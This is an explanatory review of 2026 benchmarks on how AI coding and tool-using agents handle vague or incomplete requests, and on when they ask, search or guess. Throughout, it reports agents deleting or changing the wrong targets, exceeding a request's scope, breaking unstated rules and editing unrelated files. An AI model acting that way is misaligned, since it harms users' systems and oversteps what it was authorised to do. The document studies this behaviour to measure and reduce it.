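| Delete `tmp/alex-login` from the shared production repository | Nothing, but a mistake would affect more people |

The safe action is the same in each case, but the errors differ. An agent that deletes Sam's branch has acted on the wrong target. One that deletes every branch starting with `tmp/` has also exceeded the scope of the request. Even on the right branch, forcing the deletion when an ordinary deletion would work can count as excessive scope.

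With the third wording, an agent can check when each branch last changed. If Alex's has been untouched for a year and Sam's changed yesterday, "old" means Alex's. If both are equally old, only the user knows which one to delete. If the agent then asks, UnderSpecBench records the question but never counts it as a safe success, so a lucky guess scores higher than asking, which is the sensible response. The rates of wrong targets and excessive scope are therefore better evidence of an agent's judgement than the success rate.

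### How often the agents overstepped

Ji and colleagues tested three models in three agent programs, in five combinations. The percentages are shares of all runs.

| Program and model | Safe success | Either fault | Wrong target | Excessive scope | Asked | Deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% | 25.7% | 2.5% |
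| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The fault rate of 55.8% to 67.8% in the paper's abstract covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate was 27% to 46%. Even so, every combination overstepped more often than it succeeded safely. None of the three models is among the strongest now available, so current models may have lower rates.

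Wrong targets and excessive scope overlap more than their definitions suggest. Between 84% and 95% of the runs with a wrong target also had excessive scope. In 8% to 15% of all runs, the agent acted on no wrong target but still exceeded the scope.

Agents also go beyond what was asked on other harmless tasks. In *SNARE* (2026), about one in five such tasks led to unauthorised actions, and in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if a test's prompt lists the permitted actions, the test measures whether an agent can match text rather than whether it can infer the limits.

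Excessive scope was most common in areas where one setting affects many things. It occurred in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14% to 38% in the other seven areas. For instance, an agent asked to silence one alert might edit a rule that covers several. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to these shared settings. That is plausible, but the two areas probably also relied more on simulated services, and the narrowest possible change to a shared setting can be debatable.

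### Vague targets and signs of danger

The next table compares the clearest and vaguest levels of intent and target, and the lower and higher levels of possible damage. The last two columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

| Property | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, clearest to vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Intent, clearest to vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
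| Possible damage, low to high | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

Vague targets had by far the largest effect on where agents acted, partly because of the experiment's design. If a phrase fits four objects equally well and only one is right, a random guess is wrong 75% of the time. Agents still acted in about 60% of these runs, which is the more informative result.

One combination, OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4, heavily influences the averages. Based on the separate action rates, it must have supplied about 44% of all runs and more than half of those with an action. But it can't account for the whole effect, because even if all its actions on the vaguest targets were wrong, the other four combinations must have gone from at most 20% wrong targets to at least 38%.

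Signs of possible damage hardly changed the agents' behavior, and refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. The inequality above implies that an agent should ask more often when L is larger. But danger alone is no reason to disobey a clear request, since someone who names a production branch may well want it deleted. The worrying case is a vague target on a production system, and these averages combine it with the other cases.

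The design also makes the result less certain in two ways. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the system found the same thing at both levels. The vaguer levels of intent also include hints of a production system, so agents may have acted less often there partly because of the danger.

Ji and colleagues recommend that people approve actions on shared systems, but approval may not catch every mistake. They also cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, which could mean that most requests are fine or that users have stopped reading the prompts.

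### Missing goals, context and rules

An agent can also finish the right task by means the user would have forbidden. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) score whether the agent finished the task separately from whether it used such means. They adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting directory permissions, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and each of the other six makes the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the rules (which data and actions are off limits) either ambiguous or missing.

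Completion means the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means it followed the rules in the full version, even if the version it received left them out. Success requires both. Five models, each in four agent programs, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
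| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents mostly failed to finish the task when information about the goal or context was missing, but when rules were missing, they finished it and broke those rules. Measured by completion alone, they did as well without the rules as with them. They asked a question in 32% of runs with a missing goal, but in only 5% of runs with missing rules.

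The 0% is weak evidence about the agents' judgement. The full version of the meeting task forbids opening certain profiles and validation files, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data and credentials. The version without rules drops the warnings and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction breaks a rule it had no way to infer. The version with ambiguous rules still forbids clearly secret material, but its tool descriptions also present the same files as part of the final submission.

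Some of the lost completion also comes from unstated requirements, similar to the unstated names in hidden tests. In one task, the request gives the path of an input file and some rules but no goal, and the agent is scored on whether it counts the file's lines. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly asked still failed. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed the checks on its content, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent hadn't first listed its tools and had opened a preview.

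### The model and the software around it

The agent program, or harness, controls what input the model receives and how it uses tools. Average success over the six incomplete versions ranged from 13.6% to 24.8% across models and from 16.2% to 22.2% across harnesses. The combination of model and harness mattered about as much as the model itself. The NanoBot harness had the lowest average but both the best result of the 20 pairs (30.6%, with GLM-5.3) and the worst (4.9%, with GPT-5.6 Luna).

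The two GPT models ranked first and second on the full descriptions but last on the incomplete ones. Speed explains some of the other differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro hit the five-minute limit in 17.5% of runs with incomplete descriptions, compared with 0.3% for V4 Flash. This may be the main reason Flash scored higher.

The harness also affects whether an agent asks. NullClaw's agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex program as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues recommend harnesses with a built-in way to ask. Their table only partly supports this recommendation. Runs in Codex had faults about as often as runs in OpenCode (32.6% and 32.2%) but were safe successes far less often (15.5% and 25.3%). Overall, the extra questions replaced correct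 actions and deferrals rather than harmful guesses.

### When the agent could have looked

An agent that never acts avoids every wrong target, but it is useless. Even when UnderSpecBench's requests named the target exactly, agents didn't act in 29% of runs, although some of those requests left the action unclear.

Questions take up people's time. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent that asks fifty questions about one task is slower than doing the task by hand. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that if an agent searches for a detail itself, the person stays free to help with other tasks.

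A needless question can make the result worse. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an agent asked four simulated users which year they meant. All four answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. When given the original request, the agent asked nothing and succeeded. Of the 609 questions agents asked in that study, 53% were about something the user had already stated.

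Needless questions seem less common than unsupported guesses, at least in office work. In *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026), one of nine models requested an average of 0.2 facts per task on the easier tasks with complete instructions, and the others requested almost none. When the benchmark removed information or added conflicting or irrelevant material, 22.7% of the successful results relied on something the agent hadn't confirmed.

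Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose that an agent should look up the target if a read-only search can identify it, and otherwise ask the user. In one of their tasks, an agent has to cancel a named passenger's flight reservation. The researchers varied what the search returned and measured how often agents acted without asking. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6.

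| What the search shows | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both of two matching records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One of two records, with no count | 79% | 93–100% |

The newest models followed the rule almost perfectly when the search reported how many records matched. If the count included a second record, they always opened it and never acted, and they rarely hesitated when there was only one. When the search left out the second record, they acted as if it didn't exist. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, two of these models changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations when the search returned only that account.

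Telling an agent to be careful doesn't solve this. When the search counted a second record, the earlier agents acted 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time with an added instruction to do only what the user's words authorised. The instruction also made most of them much less likely to act when there was only one record. When the search hid the second record, the instruction reduced correct and risky actions by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent can't be more cautious in one situation than in another before it asks if nothing it can read differs between them.

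Changing the search worked better. In the shop, Zhao and colleagues made the search return an account only after the customer had given a matching street address. When customers knew their address, agents never changed the wrong account, and they completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when no other customer shared the name and postcode.

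## Asking the user instead of guessing

When neither the description nor the repository contains a detail, an agent has to guess it or ask the user. Suppose a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes and a question takes five. If the agent guesses right 70% of the time, guessing wastes 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes on average, so asking is better. If it guesses right 90% of the time, guessing wastes only 3 minutes on average and is better than asking. The two options take equal time when about 83% of guesses are right.

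The first example applies the earlier rule (1 − p) × L > c, with p = 0.7, L = 30 and c = 5. The rule assumes that a question always brings the right answer. If only a share a of questions do, and the agent falls back on its guess after the others, asking is better when

a × (1 − p) × L > c.

In the 70% example, asking is worthwhile only if at least 56% of questions get the right answer. An agent can also fail to notice that something is missing, ask about the wrong thing, or fail to use the answer in its code.

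### What questions recovered in Ambig-SWE

*Ambig-SWE*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested six models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified under three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent receives the original issue and can't ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent receives a short summary written by GPT-4o and can't ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent receives the summary and has to question a simulated user.

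GPT-4o also simulates the user. It has the full issue, answers only from that text, and replies that it doesn't have the information if the answer isn't there. It also has information about which files need changing, which many people who report a bug would not have.

Every model solved significantly more issues when it could ask questions than when it had only the summary, but significantly fewer than when it had the full issue. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

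These figures are percentages of the agent's score with the full issue text, although the paper at one point describes the 80% as a share of the lost performance. An agent that solves 30% of issues from the summary, 40% with questions and 50% from the full text reaches 80% of its full-text score but recovers only half of the loss. The "up to 74%" improvement in the paper's abstract is also relative, so a rise from 20% to about 35% would count as 74%.

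The summaries contained fewer code snippets and error messages than real issues that reviewers had judged underspecified, so the experiment may exaggerate how much a typical user's answers would add. But Qwen 3 Coder also filled some gaps in the summaries from its own knowledge, which makes questions look less useful than they would be on a private project.

### Telling complete issues from incomplete ones

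In a second experiment, the agents received either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The mildest instructions only allowed questions, the moderate ones told the agent to check that it had all the necessary information, and the strongest described questions as critical to success. The table shows how often each model chose correctly, by asking when given a summary and not asking when given the full issue.

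| Model | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder scored 50%, the same as random guessing, because it never asked a question. Llama, under the moderate instructions, asked questions about 95% of the complete issues. Even Claude Sonnet 4, in its best result, asked no question about 18% of the summaries. The task was fairly easy, since a summary looks very different from a detailed bug report. A long request that lacks one important detail would probably be harder to recognise as incomplete.

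The models also differed in what they asked and in how much information they gained, measured by how far the answers changed the meaning of the text the agent had. Llama averaged 2.6 questions per issue, some as vague as whether any workarounds existed, and gained the least. Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0 and gained the most. Claude Sonnet 4 gained almost as much with 4.0 questions, a third fewer than Qwen (the paper gives 50% fewer). It explored the code first and then asked about behaviour it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user might not know.

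Getting more information from the user didn't guarantee better code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information by this measure, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. The measure treats all information as equally useful, so it can't show whether Sonnet asked about more important details or made better use of the answers.

### A second agent that decides when to ask

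*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) separates the decision to ask from the coding. One agent explores the repository and edits the code, while a second reviews the work so far and decides whether important information is missing. On shortened SWE-bench Verified issues, this pair solved 69.4% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

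The blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the study solved 54.8% of the shortened tasks without asking questions and 70.4% of the tasks with full descriptions. The single agent therefore recovered 41% of that difference, and the pair recovered 94%.

The pair asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks and solved 227 of those, compared with 153 for an agent that couldn't ask. On the other 156 tasks, the pair solved 120 and the agent that couldn't ask solved 121. The pair seems to have recognised tasks that didn't need questions, and having a second agent didn't raise the score by itself.

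The pair asked about 1,050 questions to solve those 74 additional tasks, or about 14 for each. At five minutes per question, that is more than an hour of the user's time per additional task. This could be worth it for a difficult bug but not for a small change. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4% but asked more than three times as many questions.

The single agent asked 44% of its questions in the last part of its work, when it had probably already committed to an approach. The pair asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle parts.

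### Finding the right question

Shorter programming problems make it easier to check whether a model asks about the right detail. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeClarQA, a 2023 dataset of questions and answers that fill in incomplete programming requests. HumanEvalComm contains HumanEval problems modified to be ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. It tests whether models ask useful questions, but doesn't mark exactly what is unclear in each problem.

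*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes information from 419 LiveCodeBench problems, creating 690 ambiguous points, and pairs each point with a question and an answer. At every turn, the model must either ask one question or write the code. If GPT-4o matches the model's question to one of the prepared questions, the model receives the corresponding answer. Otherwise, it receives a reply that nothing is ambiguous there.

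The models asked too few questions. The problems needed 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. When a problem had two gaps, no model asked about both in more than 8% of cases. Even when they could ask questions, the models solved 8 to 20 percentage points fewer problems than they did with complete descriptions. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer before answering didn't make it ask more questions.

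However, deleting a sentence did not always leave a real gap. One problem begins with a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0, and allows at most 100 operations, some of which remove a card. The deleted sentence guaranteed that the stack always has a card to remove. A reader can work this out, because 100 operations can't remove more than 100 cards. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, which contradicts a sentence still in the problem.

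In another problem, the task is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given text. The researchers deleted an example in which ABC becomes ABCBA, and the model produced ABCCBA. But the description still specified the shortest palindrome, so the model had enough information to answer correctly. A model is right not to ask about such points, yet the benchmark counts each as a missed question. It also counts a sensible question as needless if the question isn't on the list.

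*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports much better questioning. It uses three versions of each of 750 programming problems: one without the goal, one without some technical conditions, and one with vague terms. Over a scripted conversation, GPT-5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing conditions and Claude Opus 4.1 93%, while CodeLlama-70B obtained 39%. GPT-5-Coder was also the quickest, taking an average of 1.5 turns to obtain a detail, because it tended to put several questions in one message.

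The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks. ClarEval encourages agents to ask, and all 2,250 of its problem versions are unclear, so an agent never has to decide whether a question is necessary. Some models can apparently ask good questions when told to, but rarely do when they have to decide for themselves whether to ask.

ClarEval also reports that GPT-4o's pass rate was 8.94% on unclear descriptions and 89.02% after clarification. The 8.94% is the average for three kinds of unclear description (6.71%, 9.76% and 10.37%). Those three rates and the 89.02% each correspond to a whole number of HumanEval's 164 exercises, so this comparison probably used only those short exercises. Removing the goal from a description of a few lines can leave a model almost nothing to infer it from. In the experiments by Larbi and colleagues, incomplete HumanEval descriptions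 lowered the average score by only 22 points.

### Asking only if the answer changes the program

ClarifyGPT asks when sampled programs disagree, which fails if they all follow the same unintended reading. CONTRA deliberately generates programs for two different readings:

1. A model lists possible questions about the description and two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that don't concern required behaviour or that the description already answers.
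3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on at least one input, most of the programs for one answer agree on one output and most of those for the other answer agree on a different output.
4. It puts the most useful question to the user, then reconsiders the rest in light of the reply.

If a user asks for a program to sort a list, the two answers might be ascending and descending order. The input 3, 1, 2 would produce a different output for each answer, even if the model's ordinary programs all sorted in ascending order. Requiring most of the programs for an answer to agree also makes a bug in one of them less likely to trigger a needless question.

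Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with other methods on ClarifyCodeBench. The table gives averages for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. F1 combines the other two columns and stays low if either is low. In an example from *HiL-Bench*, an agent that finds four of five missing details by asking 50 questions has an F1 of 14.5%.

| Method | Questions that matched a gap | Gaps found | F1 |
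|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Second agent (Edwards and Schuster) | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA did best on all three measures but still missed 62% of the gaps. The second agent, which helped a lot on repository tasks, added little here. These problems have no repository to explore, so the agent had little work to review before deciding whether to ask.

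The check for questions that the description already answers was particularly useful. Removing it for GPT-5-mini cut the share of questions that matched a gap from 36.2% to 26.5%. Removing the program comparison instead cut the share to 28.0%, although the model found slightly more gaps (38.9%, up from 34.6%). The comparison evidently rejects some useful questions along with the needless ones.

Models can also learn what to ask through training. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to improve the questions models ask about software tasks. For agents that use external tools, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what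 the model will predict.

### Turning answers into working software

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests clarification on larger projects. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that paid at least $4,000 each. The agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client. After the questioning ends, two separate runs start from the saved conversation. The agent builds the software in one run and answers questions about the requirements in the other. There are 512 requirements in total, each with its own question and tests.

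GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67 of the 100 tasks. For two weaker models, the researchers varied how much information the agent could obtain. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions during coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

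Asking before coding recovered 62% of the loss for Luna and 52% for Flash. Some of this gain may come from details that matter only for passing the tests. The tests run each program through a fixed interface, and the agents' instructions tell them to ask how the client will use the software. An agent that can't ask may build something useful that the tests can't run.

Agents did worse when they could ask questions throughout the work than when they finished asking before they started. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. The agents also answered fewer questions about the requirements correctly, so they may have started coding too early and asked too little. Edwards and Schuster's pair asked many questions midway through its work and still did well, which suggests that late questions aren't always harmful.

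Across the nine models, code passed the tests for 86.3% to 91.3% of the requirements that the agent could state correctly, but for only 33.9% to 68.4% of those it stated wrongly. This correlation doesn't show that knowing a requirement caused the code to pass. The agent answered questions about the requirements in one run and wrote the code in another, so its answers couldn't have influenced the code. The two runs share a model, conversation and requirement, and any of these could affect both results.

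Difficulty alone could produce such a gap. For example, an agent might be given 100 simple requirements and 100 intricate ones. It might state 95% of the simple requirements correctly and implement 95% of them correctly, with both rates at 50% for the intricate ones. If stating a requirement correctly is unrelated to implementing it correctly within each group, the code would pass for 79% of the requirements the agent stated correctly and 54% of those it stated wrongly, even though its statements had no effect on the code.

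The comparison in the table is better evidence because it changes the information while keeping the tasks the same. It shows that more information leads to more working software, but not how much each correct answer contributes. To measure that, researchers could take the requirements an agent stated wrongly, give it the right answers to a random half of them, and compare how its new code handles the two halves.

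An agent can also state a requirement correctly and still fail to implement it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna stated that badly formed data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted every input to a list. This turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so the error never appeared.

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between how much agents asked about and how many tests they passed. Its 480 tasks ask agents to recreate open-source projects from a short, vague request, with up to 16 questions to a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most tests (38.2%), but GPT-5.5, which passed 37.2%, asked about more of the hidden requirements (73.7% versus 69.6%).

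The researchers also varied the number of questions for GLM-5.1 on 50 smaller projects. Its pass rate was 22.9% with eight questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24, even though the agent uncovered the most requirements with 24. The small drop from 16 to 24 questions could be chance, but the extra questions didn't bring another large gain.

Giving the agent example tests as files it could run produced a much larger gain, raising the pass rate from 37.4% to 61.8%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the format, because the agent could have obtained the same examples by asking. But it might not have asked for all of them, so some of the gain may come from extra information. Either way, an answer that an agent can run as a test is probably more useful than one it has to remember.

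### When the user can't or shouldn't have to answer

Simulated users are easier to question than real people because they have the answers, reply immediately and don't get annoyed by repeated questions, but they still make mistakes. In SWE-Clar, a second model reviewed 4,418 replies from the simulated client and sent 561 back for revision. About 300 of the returned replies were wrong, even though the client had the complete requirements. Nobody checks real users' replies this way, so the results probably overstate how much an agent would learn from real users.

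When a question is less likely to get a useful answer, guessing can become the better choice. In the example at the start, guessing takes 9 minutes on average. If only half of all questions get the right answer, asking takes 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5 minutes, which is slightly worse. An agent can improve its chances of a useful answer by asking about behaviour the user would recognise instead of the names of internal functions.

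A user asked about a missing detail may not have decided on it yet. SWE-Clar avoids this problem by using the requirements that clients finally confirmed, so its simulated client never changes its mind. In the real Upwork conversations, clients revealed on average 69% of the requirements missing from their first request within the first quarter of the conversation. They revealed the rest later, but the timing doesn't show whether they had only just decided on those requirements or hadn't mentioned them before.

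An undecided user may find it easier to choose between two sample outputs than to answer an open question, as with Mitsui's decision pins. A quick draft can serve the same purpose if it is easy to change, because a wrong guess then takes little work to fix.

An agent can often get a missing detail more easily from the repository than from the user. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of issues when it had asked which files to change and 38% when it hadn't, but an agent can also find those files by searching. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 depended much less on the answer, solving 67% of issues with it and 61% without.

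Searching before asking the user makes sense if it takes less time than it is likely to save. If a search has a 60% chance of finding the answer and a question would take the user five minutes, the search saves three minutes on average, so a one-minute search is worth trying first. But a search often can't reveal the desired behaviour, which was the most useful part of a bug report in RealSWE, so that is often the best thing to ask about.
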